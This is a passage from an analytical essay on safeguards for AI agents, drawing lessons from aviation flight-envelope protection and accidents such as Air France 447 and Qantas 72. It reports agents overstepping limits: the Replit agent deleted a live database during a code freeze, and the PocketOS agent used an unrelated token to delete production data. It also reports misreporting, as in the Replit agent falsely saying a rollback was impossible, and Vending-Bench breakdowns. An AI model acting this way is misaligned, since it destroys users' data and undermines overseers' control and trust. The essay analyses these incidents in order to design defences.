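| Stronger model throughout | 75.8% solved | 85.8% solved |
| Stronger, then weaker with files and history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger, then weaker with files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model throughout | 54.6% | 63.6% |

A weaker successor therefore kept part of the stronger model's advantage, and kept more of it when it had the history. When the stronger model came second, it did worse with the history. Sol solved 79.7% of tasks when it took over from Luna with only the files, but 67.5% when it also had the history, perhaps because Luna's mistakes misled it. *AgentBaton* (2026), which swapped models at 30% and 75% of a run, also found that the best way to pass on the history depended on the direction of the swap.

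Fixing a bug is a favourable case, because the full task is known from the start. Ganz and colleagues measured the share of the stronger model's advantage that survived as

(swapped − weaker) / (stronger − weaker).

For the Claude models, this figure was about 50% on the bugs but only 31% on tasks where the user revealed the requirements gradually, so that the decisive ones reached the weaker model. The migration partly resembles the second case, since a batch of payment disputes could turn up after the swap. When the successor received the full history, it was not told that another model had written that history. The company has to detect the change itself. Because its trials covered only one model version, it also has to treat even a stronger successor as unvalidated.

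### Stopped agents and charges that continue

In a team of agents, some may stop while the rest carry on. Published tests of this seem to be scarce. It is difficult to handle because an agent's silence can mean that it has finished, is slow or has stopped. Suppose the company used one agent to copy records and another to compare the databases. If the second stopped, the first would receive no error reports and might go on copying unchecked batches.

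Checking that each agent is still running would not be enough. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by the company Andon Labs, had models run a vending-machine business. In one run, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. It looked active throughout but did no work. A better test for the migration would be whether the number of checked batches keeps rising.

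In its shortest run in the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, although goods could arrive later in the day. It told a second agent to stock the machine, but the agent couldn't because the goods were not there. Checking again later would have solved the problem. Instead, the model searched for a support team that didn't exist and sent an e-mail announcing its closure, but the business did not actually close.

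The e-mail changed nothing in the simulation, so the daily fee continued. The model reported the charges to the FBI as theft. When told to continue, it replied, "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." It had lost $24 by then. A full context window does not explain such breakdowns well, since across nine models the day sales stopped had little correlation with the day memory filled up (r = 0.17).

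The models in that test are now old. In *AutoVend* (2026), a different test involving a network of vending machines, four of five agents still did worse than a fixed set of stocking rules, but this result doesn't show whether newer models would mistake an announcement for a closure. Staff can also declare a real service closed before it actually is, because its subscriptions, scheduled jobs and access rights stay active until someone cancels each of them.

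### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

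The change was to the agent's permission to act, but it was made only in words, so the agent could still alter the database. There had been warnings that instructions alone would not stop it. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion.

Nobody has established what the agent inferred. When Lemkin questioned it, it admitted acting without authorisation, which fits the known facts. Tom's Hardware used the word "panicked", in quotation marks, but nobody observed the agent panicking. The agent's other statements were unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier saved version, was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and got the data back, as Jack Vanlightly recounts. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation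 already said rollbacks covered database changes. When asked to explain an earlier action, a language model produces a plausible account that may not match the actual cause.

The database did not enforce a freeze, which could have blocked every change from the agent's account. Using a separate database for development would also have protected the live data, and Geeks Around Globe lists this separation among Replit's later fixes.

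### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a storage volume used by PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the company's test version of its system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting the volume, which was hosted by Railway, and searched for an access token that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file.

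The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the recent backups too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane wrote the account while the data was still missing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the data was later recovered, after more than 30 hours of disruption.

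The PocketOS agent noticed the initial change, an explicit fault of a kind that agents usually notice. The harm came from its workaround, which took it from the test system into the live one. DeepSeek's model received credit for the same sort of resourcefulness in Kaynar and colleagues' benchmark, where it unlocked forbidden files.

The only evidence of what the agent inferred is its later answer to Crane. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This would explain the action, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advised caution about details the agent reported about itself. Even its account of the rules is questionable. It cited an instruction against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, but deleting a storage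 volume is not a git command.

The claims about the token's powers and the location of the backups are better supported. Crane had reason to blame both suppliers, but he quotes Railway's documentation on the backups, and Railway's chief executive replied publicly that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway did not restrict the token to domain work or ask for confirmation, and PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere. Nothing forced the agent to find out which system the volume belonged to before deleting it.

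### The migration stopped at 60%

Suppose the migration agent stops after copying 120 of its 200 batches, and the approver has already let the remover clear the first 100 from the old database. The new database then holds 120,000 records and the old one 100,000, with 20,000 in both, so neither is complete. A successor that saw only the two databases might mistake the new one for a failed copy and empty it before starting again, which would destroy the only live copy of 100,000 records.

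To prevent this, the company needs a file outside the agent's context that lists every batch as copied, checked, approved for deletion or deleted. A successor should always receive that file. The rule that a human must approve deletions belongs in the system message, where compaction is less likely to remove it, and in the database settings, which enforce it even if the rule is no longer in the model's context.

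The company could have had an earlier warning from the budget. In its trials, the agent always had at least $40 left at the start of a batch. If the 120 batches cost $180, or $1.50 each, the agent will have $39 left after 174 batches, so it would start batch 175 outside its validated envelope, with 26,000 records still to copy. Asked after batch 120, the agent might well answer that it will finish, because the other 80 batches are projected to cost $120, exactly what remains of the $300. To stay inside the envelope to the end, it would have to average about $1.30 a batch, so the company could have seen after the first few batches that the agent was spending too much.

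Other work also continues after the agent stops. A deletion the approver signed earlier may still be in the remover's queue, and staff may be updating the old copies of the 20,000 records that now exist in both databases. Someone needs to check for such deletions and updates before batch 121 begins.

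## Hard and soft limits in aircraft

A database rule could have stopped the Replit agent when instructions did not, but it would also have blocked any change that turned out to be necessary. Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice between warning and blocking since the 1980s, when computers began relaying pilots' commands to airliners' control surfaces. Airbus generally blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, while Boeing generally warns the pilots.

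### Fly-by-wire

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces, such as the elevator, a hinged panel on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777. Because every command passes through software, designers can program it to limit commands that would otherwise stall the aircraft or put a damaging load on it.

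Airbus also changed what the pilot's stick does. Pulling it mainly requests a load factor, and the computers move the elevator until the aircraft delivers it. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, give the quantity that the stick controls as roughly

C* = Δn + (V₀/g) q,

where Δn is the change in load factor, q the rate at which the nose rises or falls, g the acceleration due to gravity and V₀ a fixed speed of about 240 knots. When the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft tends to hold its path, not its speed. With too little thrust it can therefore slow down without the pilot feeling anything through the stick. US rules require a pilot to keep pulling in order to fly slower than the speed for which the aircraft is trimmed. Airbus satisfied the intent of that rule by adding protections at the edge of the envelope.

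The 777 keeps the traditional feel through an extra term,

C*U = C* − K(V − V_ref),

where V is the airspeed, V_ref the speed the pilot has selected with the trim switches and K a constant. If the aircraft slows below V_ref, this term lowers the nose unless the pilot pulls.

Earlier engineering decisions therefore partly determined which kind of limits each maker chose. The pilot's controls may have mattered too, since Airbus uses a small sidestick and Boeing a full-sized control column. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union ALPA, mentions unpublished research suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a stick that moves only a little. If so, Airbus may have had to use hard limits.

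### What the limits do

Airbus calls its usual mode of control normal law. Pilots give load factors in g, so 2.5 g means a load factor of 2.5.

| Limit | Airbus A330 in normal law | Boeing 777 in its normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Full back stick gives the largest angle of attack the software allows, which is below the stall | The column becomes heavier and then shakes, but the pilot can keep pulling into a stall |
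| Load factor | −1 to 2.5 g, or 0 to 2 g with the flaps extended | The column becomes heavier, with no specific warning at 2.5 g |
| Speed | With the stick fully forward, speed settles 16 knots above the normal maximum | The pilot must keep pushing to stay above the normal maximum |
| Bank angle | At most 67 degrees | The control wheel resists, but the pilot can overpower it |
| Nose angle | 30 degrees up to 15 degrees down | No hard limit |

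A 777 crew can also disconnect the main flight computers with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, after which the controls command the surfaces directly. Rogers found no approved or obvious way for an Airbus pilot to do the same. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006), the US regulator's extra requirements for the A380, that aircraft's load limit stays active even in some backup modes and the pilot cannot override it.

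An Airbus pilot has ordinary control within the envelope, and pulling the stick fully back still produces the strongest response the limits allow. The common claim that Airbus computers overrule the pilot and Boeing computers never do therefore simplifies the difference. Airbus states that the protections survive any single system failure, but that certain multiple failures can remove some or all of them.

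Boeing uses some hard limits. The 777's stall protection prevents the pilot from trimming the aircraft to fly below a minimum speed, so the pilot has to keep pulling back to stay below it. The limit on engine thrust is more serious. Rogers describes a 777 engine available at several ratings, from about 74,000 to 84,000 pounds of thrust. The airline chooses one, and the engine's computer limits the crew to that rating, even in an emergency. In a simulator at United Airlines, a 777 that met a sudden change of wind after take-off lost 380 feet on average with 74,000-pound engines and 200 feet with 90,000-pound ones. The McDonnell Douglas MD-90, by contrast, let pilots push the throttles through a gate to get emergency thrust.

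### The argument for hard limits

Supporters of hard limits assume that most departures from the envelope are mistakes. Rogers, who wants pilots to have an override, also accepts the assumption that human error is the main cause. John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Aviation Today in 1999 that the company had looked at the two main types of fatal accident, loss of control and flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and asked how fly-by-wire could prevent them. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career, so 2.5 g is already unfamiliar.

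Airbus also studied how pilots had used the extra load that older aircraft allow. According to the FAA, it found that pilots rarely, if ever, used it to avoid collisions, and that other features of the Airbus system would have prevented most of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the limit. This is the manufacturer's own research, but it bears directly on how often pilots need to exceed the limit.

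A hard limit may also let the pilot react faster. Airliners usually have no instrument showing the load factor, and Rogers concedes that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay or weaken a recovery. A pilot who trusts the limit can pull the stick fully back at once. In its *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350, the FAA accepted that pilots may feel freer to use full stick movements and saw no safety reason to prohibit load limiting. It required the limit to allow the pilot at least 2.5 g in ordinary flight and 2 g with the flaps extended.

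The remaining premise is that the response is repeatable. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to hold the nose close to the stalling angle while the speed and the forces on the controls change. American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The accident report, which Rogers quotes, calculated that the crew could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact if they had held the best angle perfectly. Airbus pilots need only hold the stick fully back. Lauber concluded that "You don't need engineering test pilot skills to fly this airplane." On this view, giving up a little of the performance an expert could get from the aircraft is worthwhile if an ordinary crew gets more.

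### The argument for soft limits

Supporters of soft limits reply that designers cannot foresee every situation. Rogers gives the example of an A300, an older Airbus without these flight limits, whose cockpit displays all went blank for a time during an upset. Airbus had assumed that no A300 would ever roll faster than 40 degrees a second, so it designed a monitor to reset the displays if the plane appeared to exceed that rate. With a hard limit, the pilot may be unable to correct a designer's mistake of this kind.

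Sensors can also be wrong. In one case that Boeing's director of flight test described to Rogers, lightning had welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes in place. If the computers wrongly calculate that an aircraft is about to stall, a hard limit could stop the pilot from slowing down enough to land. A soft limit would also give a false warning, but the pilot could override it if the crew realised which information was false.

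Finally, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight and, under US rules, has final authority over the aircraft. Rogers argues that this authority means little if software can withhold part of the aircraft's performance. Lauber told Aviation Today that anti-skid brakes also take control from the pilot and stop the aircraft better as a result. Rogers answered that pilots can switch the anti-skid off. This part of the dispute is about who should decide, so accident figures cannot settle it. The question would need rethinking for an AI agent that has no legal responsibility of its own.

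The other premises do depend on how often things happen. Suppose pilots would exceed a limit by mistake, despite the warnings, at a rate of m times per million flights, with average harm H. Suppose they would need to exceed it on purpose at a rate of u, with average harm J if they could not. A hard limit then prevents more harm than it causes if

mH > uJ.

The argument from unforeseen situations shows only that u is greater than zero. To show that u is large enough to outweigh the mistakes, its supporters cite actual accidents.

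### Warsaw, 1993

In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a rainstorm, too fast and with a tailwind. It aquaplaned, its wheels sliding on a film of water. The pilot selected reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Neither worked at first, because the software blocked them until it registered a landing. The wings were still producing lift, so there was too little weight on the wheels, and the wheels were not spinning as they would on a dry runway. In effect, the software withheld both systems until the aircraft had slowed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an earth bank, and two people died.

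According to FlightGlobal's account of the accident report, the overrun probably would not have happened without this delay. The investigators recommended that Airbus consider giving pilots an emergency way to use the spoilers and reverse thrust regardless of what the software had registered. Airbus instead changed the conditions so that the speed brakes extend slightly when one wheel carries weight, which pushes the aircraft down. Rogers expects this to prevent a repeat of the accident but objects that pilots still have no override. An override might also help in situations that the designers did not anticipate when they changed the conditions.

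The Warsaw accident is good evidence that designers can overlook an ordinary combination of rain, wind and speed. It is weaker evidence against hard flight-envelope limits, because the software at fault was a ground-sensing system. That system also had a sound purpose, since deploying spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can cause a crash. Older aircraft had similar locks that pilots could override by hand.

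### The F-16 deep stall

The F-16 fighter had hard limits from the start. In a deep stall, an aircraft settles at a very high angle of attack, where its controls have little effect. According to Rogers, the F-16's original software did not account for this state, and its limits left pilots too little control to recover, so they had to eject. The designers later added a manual override.

The F-16 case is the clearest example for supporters of soft limits, because the limits themselves blocked the recovery. The designers had set them to keep the aircraft inside the envelope, but they were still active after it had left, when the pilot needed larger control movements to get back in. Rogers told Aviation Today that Airbus's software has a special mode for abnormal attitudes, so its designers must expect an aircraft to leave the envelope occasionally. That mode also partly addresses the F-16 problem.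 Rogers's report doesn't give a date for the F-16 events or the number of aircraft lost. Fighter pilots also fly near the edge of the envelope far more often than airline pilots do.

### China Airlines, 1985

Both sides cite the upset of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP over the Pacific in February 1985. According to Aviation Today, one of the four engines malfunctioned at 41,000 feet and the crew shut it down. The autopilot held the wings level against the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control, then disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. During the recovery the crew pulled 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco.

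Rogers cites this as a case in which pilots "needed or used" more than 2.5 g, but needing and using are different claims. The crew used 5 g and the aircraft survived, which does not show that a 2.5 g recovery would have failed. Lauber argued that an Airbus A340 would not have got into the dive, because its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to maintain speed. This is a plausible but untested prediction from the manufacturer. The 747SP had conventional controls, so its crew did not have the 777's soft protections either.

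The Warsaw and F-16 cases show that u in the inequality is above zero. They are little help in estimating its size, because nobody counts the flights on which a hard limit prevented a mistake.

### How much load is left

A higher load factor helps in a dive because it tightens the curve of the recovery. If an aircraft at constant speed V pulls out of a dive of angle γ with a load factor n, it loses

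h = (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

in altitude. At 300 knots in a 30-degree dive, this comes to about 680 feet at 2.5 g and 270 feet at 4.9 g, if the full load begins at once. Rogers also describes a simulated upset of a Boeing 727, in which the pilot pulled 3.5 to 4 g, lost over 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With only 2.5 g, the aircraft might have hit it.

The figure of 4.9 g comes from a calculation in Rogers's report about how much an A320 might withstand near the end of a flight. It treats the total load on the aircraft as the load factor times the weight:

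1. At a take-off weight of 169,750 pounds and 2.5 g, the load is 169,750 × 2.5 = 424,375 pounds.
2. The structure must withstand 50% more than this before it fails, which gives about 636,562 pounds.
3. After burning fuel, the aircraft weighs 130,000 pounds, and 636,562 / 130,000 = 4.9 g.

Rogers does not treat 4.9 g as a supported limit. The rules require the aircraft to withstand only about 3.8 g (2.5 g plus 50%) at any fuel load, and Airbus's head of engineering confirmed that no engineering analysis supported 4.9 g. The calculation behind that figure is doubtful partly because it treats the aircraft as a single weight. The engines weigh the same at the end of the flight as at the start, so their mountings would carry about 30% more load at 4.9 g than at 3.8 g. Burning fuel also changes how the load is spread along the wings.

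The calculation also uses up the entire safety margin. Without the extra 50%, the load at take-off corresponds to 424,375 / 130,000 = 3.3 g at the lower weight, so a weight-adjusted limit might safely allow somewhat more than 2.5 g, but the same engineering gaps apply. Rogers recommends research on such a limit and defends letting a pilot risk the structure as a last resort, arguing that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact."

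The extra load is available only in part of the envelope. EASA's *Normal Load Factor limiting System* (2010), a paper by the European regulator on the A350, explains that conventional aircraft can exceed the structural limit when they are fast, low and light, but fall well short of it when slow, high or heavy. The most an aircraft can pull before it stalls is roughly

n = (V/V_s)²,

where V_s is its stalling speed in level flight. To reach 2.5 g, it must fly at about 1.6 times that speed. An airliner about to land is normally slower than this, so its limit on angle of attack matters and its load limit does not.

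### The 1999 flight tests

Rogers and colleagues from the pilots' union tested both kinds of limit in flight. Four pilots flew a Boeing 777-300, and three of them also flew an Airbus A330-200. Each test imitated an escape from rising ground. The aircraft descended at 1,500 feet a minute, then the pilot applied full thrust and pulled up. In some runs the pilot pulled smoothly, aiming for 3 degrees a second as on a conventional aircraft, and in others the pilot pulled the A330's stick fully back or pulled hard on the 777's column.

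| Aircraft and speed | Rate at which the nose rose | Altitude lost | Time below starting altitude | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330 ready to land, 145 knots | 3.2°/s | 75 ft | 7.8 s | 1.38 g |
| Same, full back stick | 6.0°/s | 35 ft | 5.3 s | 1.44 g |
| A330 with flaps and wheels up, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 68 ft | 5.7 s | 1.76 g |
| Same, full back stick | 5.5°/s | 40 ft | 3.4 s | 1.83 g |
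| 777 ready to land, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 50 ft | 5.7 s | 1.6 g |
| Same, hard pull | 7.6°/s | 67 ft | 4.8 s | 1.7 g |
| 777 with flaps and wheels up, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 80 ft | 4.7 s | 1.8 g |
| Same, hard pull | 6.0°/s | 60 ft | 3.1 s | 2.25 g |

For the A330 ready to land, the report's text and plot give altitude losses of 75 feet when flown smoothly and 35 feet with full back stick, as above, while a table in the same appendix gives 82 and 52 feet. When the smoothly flown A330 got back to its starting altitude, the one with full back stick was 115 feet higher.

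A hard pull was less reliable on the 777. When configured for landing, the aircraft lost 17 feet more with a hard pull than with a gentler one, contrary to the simulator's prediction, although it climbed back sooner. The pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees, and the aircraft slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet, even at full thrust. With the flaps and wheels up, a hard pull reduced the altitude loss, but at higher loads the pilots often overshot their target nose angle.

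Rogers separates open-loop performance, which is how the aircraft responds to a set input, from closed-loop performance, in which the pilot keeps correcting towards a target. The team found no distinct open-loop advantage for the 777's soft limits over Airbus's hard ones. In closed-loop flying, the A330 gave more consistent results and reached the target sooner. These findings support the claims that hard limits make a full pull on the stick safe and its effect repeatable.

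The comparison is rough, because the two aircraft differed in weight, speed and engines, and the published figures come from single runs. The pilots who flew the A330 also had experience on the similar A320. More importantly, no run reached 2.5 g, so the tests could not show how much the extra load allowed by a soft limit would have helped.

The team nevertheless preferred soft limits, because a pilot might need the aircraft's full capability in a situation the designers had not foreseen. Rogers calls this preference "a subjective judgement". The tests could hardly have confirmed or refuted it, since the pilots had planned every manoeuvre in advance.

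The tests did show that no US airline flying these Airbus aircraft was using the full-back-stick escape that Airbus recommended, because none thought it prudent. Their pilots were using a method meant for aircraft without hard limits, and so losing much of the benefit of those limits. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests.

### Accident rates

In 2023, Airbus stated that loss-of-control accidents in flight had fallen by 89% on the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), using data through 2025, compares the fourth generation of jets, which began with the A320, with the third, which had electronic displays but mostly conventional controls. In the fourth generation, the rate of such accidents was 89% lower for those that destroyed the aircraft and 91% lower for fatal ones.

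These numbers are not evidence that hard limits are better than soft ones, because the fourth generation includes the soft-limit Boeing 777 and 787. Airbus's data include no fatal loss-of-control accidents on any fourth-generation aircraft in the last decade, so the rate was zero for both the soft-limit Boeings and the hard-limit Airbuses.

The figures are better evidence that some kind of envelope protection works, but the generations differ in other ways too. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture for the long decline in accidents. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, are a rough check because stall protection does little to prevent them. Their fatal rate was 60% lower in the fourth generation. If the same general improvements had cut loss-of-control accidents by 60% too, the rate would have fallen from 100 to 40, and something else would have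 to explain the further fall to 9. Envelope protection could explain much of that further fall, although new technology may have reduced runway excursions as well.

Airbus's definition of loss of control may also favour protected aircraft, because it excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure or malfunction, and faulty sensors are one of the main reasons to worry about hard limits. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people and involved no fly-by-wire aircraft. But soon after that count appeared, two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed after sensor faults had impaired their protections.

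### A hard limit with an override

Rogers's report recommends combining the two designs. Hard limits would normally apply, and the pilot could pull fully back to get the best performance within them. If that was not enough, the pilot could lift the limits with a deliberate action, such as pressing a switch on the stick, and use the aircraft's full capability. This would keep the quick, repeatable response the A330 showed in the tests and prevent an accidental pull from exceeding the envelope.

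Rogers later suggested to Aviation Today that each press of the button could add half a g, raising the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g and then 3.5 g. Some aircraft already had simpler overrides. On the Embraer EMB-145, for example, one button disabled the device that pushes the nose down before a stall.

Lauber objected that an extra half g could take an aircraft from the edge of a stall into a full one. This is a good reason to keep the angle-of-attack limit when the load limit is lifted, but keeping it would not help a pilot whose angle-of-attack sensors were wrong. Lauber also said that pilots would need training to use the button and that there were no data to base the training on. The tests partly support this objection, since airlines had not even adopted the full-back-stick escape that Airbus already recommended. A ground-proximity warning may come as little as five seconds before impact,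 which leaves almost no time to decide whether to press an unfamiliar button.

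## When the protection itself fails

Hard and soft limits both depend on measurements. A computer that keeps an aircraft out of a stall needs a reading of the angle of attack, and a rule that stops an agent at $300 needs a running total of the agent's spending. The event that makes a safeguard necessary can also remove the data it relies on. For example, ice in an aircraft's speed sensors makes the aircraft harder to fly and may switch off its stall protection at the same time.

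A broken safeguard fails open if it lets actions pass unchecked and fails closed if it blocks them. Neither is always right. In a power cut, the electric lock on a fire exit should open, but the one on a vault should stay shut. An aircraft in flight cannot fail closed, because blocking every command would leave nobody in control. Designers instead use reversion, an automatic switch to a simpler control mode after a failure, often with fewer protections.

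In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts that the designers expected to fail separately. The chance that a safeguard is missing when someone needs it is

P(missing and needed) = P(missing) × P(needed | missing),

where the last term is the chance of needing the safeguard at a time when it is missing. Suppose the migration company's checker is down for 1% of batches and the writer damages 1% of batches. If the two are unrelated, a damaged batch goes unchecked once in 10,000 batches. If both tools use the same network, and the writer damages 20% of batches while the checker is down, it happens once in 500. A designer who multiplied the two separate rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

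### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency.

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight computers normally use the median of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both. This method works well when one probe fails, but three probes that ice up together can all give a similar false speed. The computers therefore also check whether the speed in use has fallen by more than 30 knots in one second, which is faster than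 an airliner's actual speed is likely to fall.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes at 35,000 feet, and the computers detected the sudden drop in measured airspeed as intended. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls reverted from normal law to alternate law. Pulling the stick still commanded a load factor, and the load limit still applied, but the stall protection was gone.

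The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed, and left its flight envelope in less than a minute. By then the left-hand display was showing the correct speed again, after showing the wrong one for 29 seconds.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Controls revert to alternate law, nose starts to rise | Sounds briefly twice |
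| 46 seconds | Angle of attack about 6 degrees and rising | Starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 min 40 s | Angle of attack above 40 degrees, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Stops |
| Soon after 2 min 10 s | Pilot pushes the nose down, angle of attack decreases | Starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | Hits the sea | |

The warning stopped because of another safeguard. A vane that measures the angle of attack needs enough airflow to work, so the computers treat its readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings, but the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling up again, which silenced it. The BEA doubts that this decided the outcome, since it was probably already too late to recover,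 but a crew in that position would naturally take the silence as a sign of improvement.

Alternate law also kept a feature that regulators had accepted only because of a protection that alternate law removed. The A330 still held its flight path but not its speed, so with too little thrust it could slow down until it stalled without the pilot touching the stick. The BEA thinks this may have helped to hide the approaching stall from the pilot. The migration company could create a similar dependency by giving the remover broad deletion rights because a human approves each deletion. If the approval service failed, the remover would still have those rights.

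The cockpit messages did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. They showed that the autopilot had disconnected and that protections were lost, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The crew noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings but never started the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which would have had them hold a suitable nose angle and thrust. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

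Reversion alone therefore need not cause a crash. The designers assumed that the pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but a crew that had lost control of the flight path could do neither. The BEA says that in such a case the safety model is in "common failure mode". It also found that crews in similar earlier events had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the problem was not limited to these pilots.

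The courts have had to decide who was to blame, because the investigators do not assign blame. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and Air France said it would appeal too. No ruling on either appeal appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

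The prosecution focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor problems. The BEA's findings partly support both points. The two co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the airline modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. The convictions concern how the companies managed a known fault, so they provide little evidence about whether alternate law was a good design.

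### Qantas 72

Stall protection that stays on can also cause harm. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian transport safety investigators' report, concludes that the unit probably attached one measurement's label to another's value. The unit marked its airspeed and angle-of-attack data as valid, so the flight computers faced a silent fault.

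Two minutes later, the computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

The computers processed the angle of attack as follows:

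1. They compared the values from all three units.
2. If the values agreed, they used the average of the first two.
3. If either of the first two differed significantly from the others, they used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds.

This worked for a single spike, which would normally end within the 1.2 seconds. But a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first would arrive just as the memorised value expired, and the false reading could get through. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike showed 50, the average of the first two units would be 26 degrees. That is far into a stall, and lowering the nose would be the right response if the angle were real. The median of all three units would still be 2 degrees, and the A330 did use a median for airspeed.

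The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but the ATSB judged that the design met the certification standard for a hazard of this severity. The spiking was also rare, with three known cases in 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw. To find it, someone would have had to consider repeated spikes and then try the right interval between them.

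Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. The new software also checks each source for inconsistent or oscillating readings and rejects a faulty source for the rest of the flight (ATSB, 2011). Until the new software was ready, pilots had instructions to switch off the affected unit by hand.

This fix has a drawback, though probably a small one. An aircraft that permanently drops a source has only two left, which brings it closer to the point where its protections shut off, as they did on Air France 447. In deciding how readily a system discards data, designers have to weigh the risk of acting on false readings against the risk of dropping good ones and losing a protection that was still usable.

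### The 737 MAX and the A320

A safeguard that reads only one sensor cannot check its readings against another. The MCAS function on Boeing's 737 MAX automatically moved the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing did not class MCAS as envelope protection and described it as a way to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. It is still relevant here because it acted automatically near the edge of the envelope on data it could not check.

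Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong, so switching the system off is often the only safe response. A third sensor lets the computer outvote a faulty one, unless the other two have failed in the same way.

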